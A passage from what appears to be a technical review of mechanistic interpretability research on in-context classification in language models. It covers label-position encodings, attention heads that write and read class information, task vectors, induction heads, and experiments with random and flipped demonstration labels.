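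So label words are less special than the anchor hypothesis suggests. The label position is the first place where the model can combine a text with its label, but the forerunner token encodes the text more cleanly, and later tokens can hold copies of the text-label pairing.

### Two kinds of information in one vector

Gao and Gao found that the class of the sentence affects the attention keys at the label position, while the identity of the label affects the values. A classifier can find both the text and the label in the same vector, but that does not show how the model uses them.

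Consider a demonstration from their paper, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", with the invented label "bar". In the first layers, the vector at "bar" mainly represents the token itself. Heads in the middle layers then add the class of the sentence, which here is a complaint. In a much simplified version, the vector has two coordinates. The first is +1 for "foo" and −1 for "bar", and the second is +1 for a compliment and −1 for a complaint. The position then holds

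r = (−1, −1)

A head computes its key and its value by multiplying r by two different matrices. If the key matrix picks out the second coordinate, the key is −1, for "complaint". If the value matrix picks out the first, the value is −1, for "bar". A later head with a query for "complaint" will match the key and copy the value. Real models work the same way, except that each kind of information is spread over many coordinates.

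Changing one part of the demonstration at a time should therefore have different effects.

| Demonstration | Key | Value | What it contributes when the query is a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter rude → bar | complaint | bar | support for "bar" |
| The soup was cold and the waiter rude → foo | complaint | foo | support for "foo" |
| A gorgeous evening with old friends → bar | compliment | bar | little, since the key no longer matches |
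| The bill was wrong and nobody apologised → bar | complaint | bar | support for "bar", as before |

Gao and Gao made all three changes, using Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each time, they took keys or values at the label positions in the changed prompt and patched them into the original prompt.

In the first experiment, exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt moved the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen. Copying only the values at the label positions, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of the effect. In the eight heads with the clearest preference for matching labels, copying the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying the keys moved it by 0.56 nats in the wrong direction. The label's identity is also quite concentrated. Qwen's attention heads share their keys and values in groups. Of the 72 groups in layers 21 to 29, three carried about half of the effect, and a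 single group in layer 24 carried a quarter.

The second change replaced a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class and kept the label. In prompts with six demonstrations, this moved the margin by −2.87 nats, and copying the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35 nats (82%) of that shift. For the eight clearest heads, the keys accounted for −0.55 nats and the values for +0.10, the reverse of the pattern for exchanged labels.

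The effect is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, where changing the sentence moved the margin by only −0.23 nats. Copying keys and values together in layers 7 to 13 moved it by −0.15 nats, as did copying them in layers 14 to 20. Copying them in the first seven or last seven layers had almost no effect. The effects of the two middle bands add up to more than the total, presumably because the same information passes through both. These results place the class information in the middle layers, but they do not show that it acts through the keys, because the patches combined keys and values.

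The third change, the control, replaced the sentence with a different one of the same class and length. It moved the margin by 0.08 nats on average, and no patch from the changed prompt moved it by more than 0.06. Gao and Gao conclude from this that only the sentence's class affects the answer, whatever else the label position may store. This is compatible with the richer text encoding that Cho and colleagues measured, because a vector can hold information that the model does not use for the task. But an average near zero could also hide effects that raise the margin in some prompts and lower it in others. Each task also had only two classes, so finer distinctions between sentences were of little use.

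### The heads that write the class

In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label position back to the words of the sentence and add the class to the label's residual stream. For any one task, they all write along a single direction, u, whatever the label is. Complaints push the vector one way along u and compliments the other. On held-out prompts, the sign matched the prediction in at least 95% of cases.

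No single writer head carried more than 5% of the effect in the patching experiments, but the top twenty together carried between 64% and 92%. Removing six named writer heads did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. The evidence for the writer heads therefore comes from the patching results and the direction the heads share. Lists of individual heads are much less reliable here.

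These heads read the words of the sentence, whereas the forerunner token heads described by Cho and colleagues read the colon after it. Both routes could exist in one model, but nobody has shown this because the two papers studied different models. A second route would explain why blocking attention from labels to their forerunner tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by only 3.4 points, since the labels could still take the class from the text itself.

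Gao and Gao also wrote the class into label positions by hand. They chose features that the models failed to learn from any number of demonstrations, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. Adding u at the label positions raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Supplying only the key, or only the class of the query, had almost no effect, so the gain apparently required both. The test shows that later layers can use a class once it is present, and that the models failed at these tasks at an earlier stage.

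In SmolLM3, adding u over several layers raised the margin more than adding the same amount at one layer. A fixed amount added at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading it over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the single addition raised the margin by only 0.20 nats and the spread one by 0.69. Gao and Gao suggest that each layer reworks what the previous ones wrote, so a large amount added all at once misses some of this processing.

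The preprint is new, and Gao and Gao ran all of its reported checks themselves, on fresh prompts and in two further models. The separation of keys and values in particular needs testing by another group. Other work supports the more general claim that label positions hold information about the preceding text and that the model uses it.

### Local and global task vectors

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model might combine several demonstrations into one summary of the task, which they called a task vector, before it answers. They computed this vector by averaging the last token's vector in a chosen layer over many prompts for the same task. When they inserted the average into a prompt without demonstrations, the model performed the task almost as well as if it had seen them.

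In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a global task vector and contrast it with local task vectors, the vectors at individual label positions. The paper continues the group's 2024 work on short and long strings and compares two kinds of task. Knowledge tasks, such as naming a country's capital, use associations the model already has. In categorisation tasks, such as sorting strings by length, the demonstrations define the rule, and one demonstration is not enough to show where the boundary lies.

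In the capitals task, accuracy held up until the vectors at all the demonstrations' answers were erased, which makes sense if a single pair such as China and Beijing is enough to identify the task. In the string task, accuracy fell gradually as more of these vectors were erased, so each demonstration seems to have contributed information that the others didn't.

Zheng and colleagues then inserted vectors from real prompts into dummy prompts. They put the global vector in the last position of a prompt with no demonstrations. They put the local vectors in the label positions of a prompt with random labels, as in the 2024 experiment. The table shows LLaMA-7B's best accuracy, in percent, on some of the tasks. These results use global vectors averaged over many prompts and local vectors taken from one prompt at a time.

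| Task | Real demonstrations | Global vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a random string longer than five characters? | 80 | 56 | 65 |
| Is a digit five or more? | 69 | 57 | 65 |
| Is y at least as large as x? (8 demonstrations) | 59 | 49 | 59 |
| Country to capital | 86 | 92 | 80 |
| Adjective to antonym | 86 | 79 | 81 |
| Person to religion | 87 | 71 | 80 |

In the three categorisation tasks, accuracy with the global vector stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the local vectors recovered part or all of the accuracy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that local vectors merge into a global one in knowledge tasks but remain separate in categorisation tasks. If so, a model classifying by an arbitrary rule would still store its demonstrations at the label positions, and no summary at the end of the prompt would replace them.

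The two kinds of patch were tested with different dummy prompts, though. The prompt for local vectors had a 0 or 1 after every item, which showed the answer format. The prompt for the global vector had no examples, and Zheng and colleagues report that in the failed cases the model often ranked some other token highest, which counted as an error. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing format. The pattern also has exceptions. With Vicuna-7B, the global vector reached 80% on the task of comparing x and y, compared with 57% for both the local vectors and real demonstrations.

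When Zheng and colleagues averaged the local vectors of one prompt and put the average at every label position, LLaMA-7B scored 0% on all five knowledge tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that local vectors in these tasks become more alike in the later layers, so that averaging works. A mixture of several capitals may simply be a useless replacement for each one, but the result still does not support the idea that these vectors are interchangeable.

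Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations that precede it. This led them to predict that one vector would fail to represent mappings of high rank, roughly those in which many independent features of the input affect the output separately. They confirmed the failure in practical language models and suggest inserting several vectors instead. A two-class boundary need not have high rank, so this limit probably doesn't explain the results on the string task, but it is a second reason to doubt that the model always compresses its demonstrations into a single vector.

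### Why the reported depths differ

The experiments place the transfer of information into label positions at quite different depths.

| Source | Model | Evidence | Layers | Share of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT2-XL | cutting label words off from earlier text changes the output | first 5 of 48 | 0–10% |
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | patches of label positions work best | 6–10 of 32 | about 20–30% |
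| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | text encoding appears at the label, then fades | roughly 28–35 of 80 | about 35–45% |
| Gao and Gao | Llama-3.2-3B | patches from a changed sentence move the margin | 7–20 of 28 | 25–75% |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B | writer heads add the class | 10–23 of 36 | about 30–65% |

Wang and colleagues, whose test gave the earliest figure, cut only the first or the last layers, so they could not have found a peak in the middle. Their cut also removed information about the format, and damage in layer 3 affects every later layer. A patch from a prompt with one changed sentence leaves the format intact and isolates the class.

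How early information reaches a label position also depends on the kind of information. Zheng and colleagues found that the length of a string was clearest at the label positions in layer 2 of LLaMA-7B and faded in later layers. Removing this information did serious harm in the early layers and very little from about layer 13 on. They take this to mean that the label positions by then hold a more abstract version of the pairing. The answer position may also have received most of the information it needs by that depth, which would fit with patches of label positions working best in layers 6 to 10. In either case, a surface property such as length can reach the label almost immediately. Whether a review is a complaint depends on how its words combine, and the model needs several layers to compute this before any head can copy the result.

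The models and prompts also differ. GPT2-XL performed poorly on some of its tasks, while Qwen3-4B was given up to twelve demonstrations with invented labels and usually answered correctly. Changing a sentence's class in GPT2-XL and patching one band of layers at a time would show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the model.

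## How the model reads the label positions to answer

When the model reaches the answer position, each label position already holds a label and the class of the text before it. The model still has to find the labels whose texts match the query and turn them into a prediction. This lookup is a form of induction, in which the model finds an earlier point in the text that resembles the current one and copies what followed it.

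### Matching by class instead of by token

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the simplest case. Suppose a text mentions "Lake Baikal" and later reaches the word "Lake" again. An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first copies each token into the position after it, so that the position of "Baikal" also records "Lake". At the second "Lake", the other head, called the induction head, looks for a position that records "Lake", finds "Baikal" and makes it more probable as the next word. With A and B standing for any two tokens, the rule is

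A B … A → B

Matching identical tokens isn't enough for classification, because the token at the answer position is a colon and so is the token before every label in the demonstrations. A head that matched only the token would attend equally to all the labels and copy a mixture of them. To pick out the right ones, it has to match the information about the texts in the vectors. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models do this kind of approximate matching, in which the current token only needs to resemble an earlier one. They had causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models without MLPs, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

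Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the idea by ablation in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ran the models on repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head by how much it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Then they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with averages. In one task, the model had to label fruit-animal pairs "Foo" and furniture-profession pairs "Bar". They left out demonstrations that shared a word with the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so matching exact words could not help.

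With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B reached 99.4% accuracy. Removing the 3% of heads that scored highest for exact copying lowered this to 69.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 98.3%. The copying heads therefore also contribute to matching by category. Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy fell to 82.2%, so this induction pattern accounts for a little over half of the loss from removing the heads, and the heads must also contribute in some other way.

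Other heads may specialise in copying by meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found "concept" induction heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and handle tasks such as word-by-word translation. Removing the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A high induction score on random sequences is therefore an unreliable way to find the heads that match by class. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that removing the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about a nat, the opposite of what Crosbie and Shutova's result in Llama-3-8B would suggest. The two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has worked out which difference is responsible.

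### Retrieval and the routes around it

Cho and colleagues call the lookup "feature retrieval and copy", the third step of their account. They counted a head in Llama 3 70B as an induction head if it gave the label positions at least five times the attention they would get if attention were spread evenly. These heads were most common after the layers that copy the text into the label. More than half failed a second test, which required them to give enough attention to labels of the query's own class.

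Cho and colleagues conclude that only a minority of heads compare texts in a way that suits the task, and that the others copy labels almost at random. They probably undercount the suitable heads, because their prompts had only four demonstrations and two of the six datasets have five or six classes. The correct label was therefore often missing from the prompt, and no head could pass their test. Their comparison of the best head with the average head can overstate how good the best head is, because they picked the best of a layer's 64 heads separately for each prompt. That would produce a high score even if the heads varied at random. Comparing datasets gives better evidence of real differences between heads, because many of the same heads passed on several datasets. The overlap was incomplete, so some heads seem to be useful only for certain tasks.

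When Cho and colleagues cut attention from the answer position to the labels in every layer of Llama 3 8B, the demonstrations lost a little over half of their benefit. Cutting it only in the lower half of the layers did nearly as much damage, lowering accuracy by 10.0 points. Cutting it only in the first quarter lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Either attention to the labels in the upper half contributes little in this model, or it depends on information the answer position collected in the lower layers.

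The rest of the benefit, nearly 8 points, gets past even the full cut. Cho and colleagues suggest several bypasses:

- Several copies of the three-step circuit could run in parallel, with different heads in one layer performing different steps.
- The model could decode its encoding of the query directly into a label, as it must when it has no demonstrations. The demonstrations would still help by improving that encoding.
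- The answer position could copy from earlier forerunner tokens. Each of these was once the place where the model predicted a label, so it may already hold the result of a lookup.

Cutting all attention between forerunner tokens, as a test of the last route, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The route seems to exist, but it is too weak to explain most of the missing benefit.

### Attention as a learned similarity

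What counts as a match depends on two matrices in each head. If h is the vector at the answer position and rⱼ the vector at label position j, the head's score for that label is

scoreⱼ = (W_Q h)·(W_K rⱼ) / √d

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, compare the head's query matrix, W_Q, and key matrix, W_K, to the two towers of a retrieval system, which encode two kinds of object separately and learn to give matching pairs a high dot product. Training can thus produce a measure of similarity that depends on a text's class rather than its wording.

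In one example, a prompt for GPT2-large labels "love" and "like" as "bar", and "eight" and "two" as "foo". The model then labels "one" as "foo". In one head of layer 22, the key at the first "bar" resembles words such as "kisses" and "charms", and the value resembles "BAR" and "Barron".

In a larger test, Yu and Ananiadou used five datasets with the labels "foo" and "bar" and identified twelve important heads in each of Llama-7B and GPT-J, six for each label. They report that intervening in these heads lowers average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, but this average covers only the removal of the six heads that support the correct label. In Llama-7B, removing the "foo" heads made the model answer "bar" to nearly everything, so accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was correct and rose from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct. This shows that a few heads supply most of the support for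 "foo", but not that they compare texts, because a fixed penalty on "foo" would have the same effect.

The evidence for matching comes from changes in attention. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels so that "bar" became correct, attention to "foo" in the "foo" heads fell by 22% in Llama-7B, and attention to "bar" in the "bar" heads rose by 91%. The pattern in GPT-J was similar. However, the last two demonstrations always belonged to the query's class, so heads that simply attended more to recent labels would have shown the same shift.

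Recency had a strong influence. Across four orderings of the demonstrations, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 31 points in Llama-7B and 38 in GPT-J. Removing the effect of position from the twelve heads reduced these deviations by 23% and 11%, respectively. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that the rest arises in earlier layers, where demonstrations closer to the answer position also have more influence on the vector there. Cho and colleagues found that texts close together in the prompt get similar encodings, which offers a compatible explanation.

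The same account explains why models favour the label with the most demonstrations. Each demonstration adds its own share of attention, so three moderate matches for one label can outweigh two for another. When Yu and Ananiadou amplified what the heads copied from the rarer label, the effect of the imbalance on accuracy shrank by 29% in Llama-7B and 15% in GPT-J.

### The query's class and the heads that use it

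A cleaner test of matching changes the query but keeps the demonstrations fixed. Gao and Gao did this in Qwen3-4B, where replacing the query with one from the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads at the answer position, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, lowered it by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the full shift. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05 nats.

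These two heads write a representation of the query's class, which Gao and Gao call the query code. It is nearly perpendicular to u, the direction that marks the class at the label positions (the cosine between them is 0.07). The two vectors can still match because W_Q transforms one and W_K the other before the head compares them. The W_Q of a head that reads the labels, together with the keys, determines the only directions in h to which the head responds. For the heads in layers 24 to 29, these directions contained 64% of what the two heads wrote, compared with 4% for the same number of random directions. When Gao and Gao kept the query vectors in layers 24 to 35 at their original values, patching the two heads had almost no effect, so the query code acts by changing where later heads attend.

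About ninety of those later heads are readers, meaning that at the answer position they attend more to labels of the query's class than to other labels. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, roughly the whole intact margin on such prompts (about 0.7 nats), while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Removing only the most important reader lowered the margin by just 0.09 nats.

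Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers by the limited strength of each head. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The readers evidently also differ in the information they supply, since amplifying a few of them did not make up for losing the others. On prompts with rare words as labels, keeping only three of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of those three by four still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse.

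The readers directly contribute only a small part of the answer. In an exact breakdown of the 0.68-nat margin, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 nats, attention in the readers' main layers, 21 to 29, contributed 0.14, and the last MLPs subtracted 0.11. This breakdown assigns each component what it adds directly to the output, even if its information came from an earlier component. Patching gives a better idea of the path the information takes. Twenty readers carried about 60% of the difference between a prompt and its class-flipped counterpart. A quarter to a third of the readers' effect passed through late attention heads, 30–40% passed through late MLPs, and the rest went straight to the output.

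### How attention depends on the number of matching labels

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere. Many heads put this unspent attention on the first position in the prompt, known as the attention sink. Gao and Gao combine the sink and the labels in one formula for a reader's attention:

m = n_m e^L / (n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink))

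The symbols are as follows:

- m is the share of the reader's attention that goes to matching labels, meaning those whose texts have the same class as the query.
- n_m is the number of matching labels, and N is the number of all labels in the demonstrations.
- L is the score of a matching label before the exponential. The formula measures scores relative to a non-matching label, which has a score of 0 and therefore contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator.
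- L_sink is the score of the first position.
- n_rest is what all remaining positions together contribute.

The formula is just the attention softmax with similar positions grouped together. The empirical claim is that L, L_sink and n_rest stay the same for a given head when the demonstrations change. Because n_rest and L_sink appear only in the sum n_rest + e^(L_sink), we can estimate L and that sum, but not n_rest and L_sink separately.

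The table uses illustrative constants, L = 3 and n_rest + e^(L_sink) = 40. Since e³ is about 20, six matching labels contribute about 120 to a total of 167.

| Demonstrations | Classes | Matching labels | Predicted m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | 0.79 |

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-demonstration prompts with two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. The 0.1 margin is a weak test for some of these heads, because they gave matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention. With the same constants, the formula also predicted attention in prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

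The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 on the median error, but the medians were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. For example, one reader in layer 29 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. The sharpest readers in Qwen also kept about 0.35 of their attention on the sink at both prompt lengths, whereas the formula implies that extra matches should draw attention away from it. Adding demonstrations therefore seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among more labels, though Gao and Gao cannot explain why the amount is nearly fixed.

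### The repeat signal

Qwen reads the labels much more reliably when they repeat. It gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. More demonstrations provide more information about the task, so these figures alone do not show that repetition matters. But Qwen could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if the other labels in the prompt repeated.

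Gao and Gao compared four-demonstration prompts in which two labels each appeared twice with copies in which all four labels were different. At the answer position, a single direction in the residual stream, which they call g, separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on held-out examples. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Later heads then combine, at the answer position, the information from the label positions.

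The signal works mainly by lowering the attention sink's score. In three readers, adding g to a prompt without repeats lowered that score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. With four demonstrations, two of which match, and the again illustrative values L = 3, n_rest = 10 and e^(L_sink) = 30, the formula gives the matching labels 0.49 of the attention. Without the signal, the sink's score would be 3.65 nats higher, so the matching labels' share would drop to 0.03 and nearly all the attention would go to the sink.

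It is less certain that g represents repetition alone. Replacing repeated labels with new ones also removes the prompt's consistent rule, because two texts of the same class then have different labels. Removing the sixteen detector heads shifted the repeated-label prompts only about halfway along g towards the altered prompts, and Gao and Gao do not know what accounts for the other half. The path from g to the answer is also only partly known, since removing g from the query vectors of twenty readers undid just a quarter to a third of its effect on the margin.

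Llama-3.2-3B has a weaker version of this control. It gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Gao and Gao suggest that the repeat signal prevents a model from copying labels when the prompt doesn't establish a reliable pairing. They tested this by training 3.4-million-parameter transformers from scratch on an artificial classification task. When labels in the training prompts always followed a consistent rule, the models learned the task without developing the signal, and repetition made no difference to the margin. They then changed the training data so that whenever no label repeated, the query's label was a random new one, which made copying from those prompts always wrong. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed the signal, with margins of about 9 nats on prompts with repeats and 2 nats on the others.

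The experiment shows that this training pressure can produce a repeat signal, but not that ordinary text exerts the same pressure. Public checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 7B are at least compatible with that possibility. At the first checkpoint Gao and Gao tested, the model could already copy repeated labels and usually did not output unrepeated ones. It began matching by class later, by 630 billion tokens of training.

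### Brake heads and the order of demonstrations

Readers attend more to recent labels. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, which gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an equally good match at the start. Qwen's 24 brake heads, in layers 22 to 34, counteract this by lowering the probability of the most recent label.

Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, and left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The brakes therefore make the average answer less confident but also less dependent on order. Even with the brakes in place, changing the order of the demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts, although the average margin stayed the same. The brakes also act on the meaning of label words, which becomes important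 in larger models.

Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because a preference for the last label hurts performance on such prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, so the number of demonstrations made no clear difference. Both copies became about three times as dependent on their readers. What causes the brakes to develop is still unknown.

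### How much the named heads reproduce

If the account is complete, the heads it includes should produce the answer without the others. Gao and Gao tested this by keeping 79 heads and the late MLPs at the answer position and replacing the output of every other head there with its output from a similar prompt. They report that the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare-word labels (59% preserved) and from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for symbols such as "foo" (49% preserved). Random sets of about the same size preserved 14% or less.

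With 110 more heads that mattered for natural labels, the margin exceeded the intact model's by 1.26 nats for rare words and 0.89 for symbols. These 189 heads, about a sixth of Qwen's total, are therefore enough to choose the right label. They produce more confidence than the full model has because the heads left out include more that lower the margin. The test covers only the final lookup, since all other positions, including the labels, ran with every head intact.

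SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results with 122 and 163 heads, but several connections between the parts differ.

| Connection | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that encode the query's class | two carry 40% of the effect | spread over more heads | spread over many heads |
| Share of a class flip that passes through twenty readers | about 60% | all of it | 45–54% |
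| Late heads and MLPs process the readers' output | yes, about two thirds | yes, about two thirds | no detectable effect |
| Adding the repeat signal raises the margin | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing the repeat detectors closes the lookup | yes, partly | no, the margin rises by 0.90 nats | unclear, the margin falls by 0.39 nats |

Gao and Gao attribute the results in the last row to other information that the detector heads carry, and they consider the heads' effect on the answer established only in Qwen. In Llama, the readers' role also depends on the prompt. Removing twenty readers reduced the margin by 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations. With six demonstrations, the margin was only 0.40 nats before any were removed, and removing them had no detectable effect.

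## Tests with random and flipped labels

Attention heads that copy the labels of matching demonstrations should copy wrong labels as readily as correct ones, so a model that classified only in this way would give wrong answers when the labels in the prompt were wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, and performance fell by no more than 5 points in nearly every model they tried.

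### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, but they tested the two largest models on only six. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. In the random condition, they gave each demonstration a label picked at random from the task's labels.

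Each model made its predictions with two methods. In the usual direct method, the model picks the most probable label after the query. In the channel method, the label comes before the query, and the model picks the label that makes the query's text most probable. Random labels lowered the average score by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. With the direct method, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than assigning the task's own labels at random. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. If so, the model gets the link between a text and its label from pretraining.

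When the demonstrations' labels were always wrong, which in a two-class task is the same as flipping them, the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, dropped by nearly 10 points. The demonstrations kept 92% to 100% of their benefit for GPT-J on multiple-choice tasks and for a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts containing demonstrations.

These results are weaker evidence that the pairing hardly matters than they appear, because several of the models were poor classifiers to begin with. With the direct method, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose. The averages also obscure exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

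### Datasets where correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at the datasets one by one. They used the direct method on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and fitted a straight line to the results:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is the accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁, called sensitivity, was as high as 0.309 on average. At that slope, accuracy falls by about 31 points when the labels go from all correct to all wrong, and by about half that when the labels in a two-class task are random.

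Sensitivity varied widely between datasets. On some it was slightly negative, so wrong labels did no harm. On a hate-speech dataset it reached 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. The models could barely classify examples from the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, which supports the suspicion about Min and colleagues' averages.

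A second measure relates the loss to what the demonstrations contribute:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

A model that scores 60% without demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 76% with random ones has a ratio of 0.2, meaning that pairing inputs with their correct labels accounts for a fifth of the accuracy gained from demonstrations. Both measures rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16 and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail.

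The 80-point gap on hate speech may be partly due to label frequencies. Suppose nine tenths of the texts in a dataset are harmless. A model that ignores which label goes with which text and repeats the most common label in the prompt would score 90% with correct labels and 10% when all of them are wrong, a sensitivity of 0.8. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations on several uneven datasets, including the hate-speech one. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. So the pairing of texts and labels does matter on these datasets, though less than the 80-point gap suggests.

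### Why random labels are a weak test

Random labels remove the consistent pairing between inputs and labels without introducing the opposite one. In a two-class task, the right and wrong labels roughly cancel out, so the model's existing associations with the label words determine the answer, even if their influence is slight.

The margin splits into R, the part that follows the demonstrations, and P, the part that follows what the label words mean. The table shows how far the original, correct label leads the other one, in nats, for two hypothetical models. It assumes that the effects of random labels cancel exactly.

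| Model | R | P | Natural (P + R) | Random (P) | Flipped (P − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pairing | 0 | 2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Depends mostly on the pairing | 3 | 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

Both models answer correctly with random labels, so their accuracy would be the same. But in the second model, the demonstrations have six times as much influence as the meaning of the label words. Only the flipped prompt distinguishes the two models. Good accuracy with random labels is therefore evidence that P is above zero, but it doesn't show how large R is.

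The margin stays at 2 nats in the first model but drops from 3.5 to 0.5 nats in the second. Min and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiment could not detect this kind of change.

### A rising share of flipped labels

Wei and colleagues ran the stronger test in 2023. They used five model families:

- GPT-3, in four sizes that apparently run from 350 million to 175 billion parameters
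- InstructGPT and Codex, two other OpenAI families of undisclosed size
- PaLM, Google's model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters
- Flan-PaLM, the same three models after further training on instructions, which behaved differently and belong with the effects of later training

The test used six two-class datasets covering film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, duplicate questions, textual entailment, financial news and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and tested 100 items per dataset, each with a new set of demonstrations. As before, accuracy means agreement with the original labels.

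The accuracy of small models stayed nearly flat as the share of flipped labels rose. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to about 50% with all labels flipped, but no lower. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Swapping every answer would have lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy to 9.7%, and swapping about 84% of them would have lowered it to 22.5%.

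A simple extension of the R and P calculation shows why the curves differ. If each flipped demonstration cancels one correct demonstration, then with a share s of the labels flipped, the original label leads by

P + (1 − 2s)R

The lead reaches zero when s = (1 + P/R) / 2. With R = 3 and P = 1, the model switches to the flipped labels once more than two thirds of the demonstrations have them. If R and P are equal, the lead reaches zero only when every label is flipped, and accuracy is then near 50%, as it was for GPT-3. If P is larger than R, the model never switches, and its accuracy may hardly change.

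Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meanings of label words emerges with scale. Larger models presumably have stronger associations for those words, so it is less obvious that they should also be better at overriding them. The three PaLM models provide the best evidence because they share their training data and procedure and differ only in size.

The other model families support the claim less well. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed their size order. They also count all GPT-3 models as "small", including the one with 175 billion parameters, because none of them falls below chance accuracy when the labels are flipped. This makes the claim partly circular, since a large model that cannot flip its answers is counted as small. A safer conclusion is that size helps within a family and that training also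 matters.

Flipped labels affect small models too. When their accuracy falls to 50%, the demonstrations have changed a large share of their answers. An average near 50% may also include some datasets on which the model follows the flipped labels and others on which it does not. On the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, even small models followed the flipped labels.

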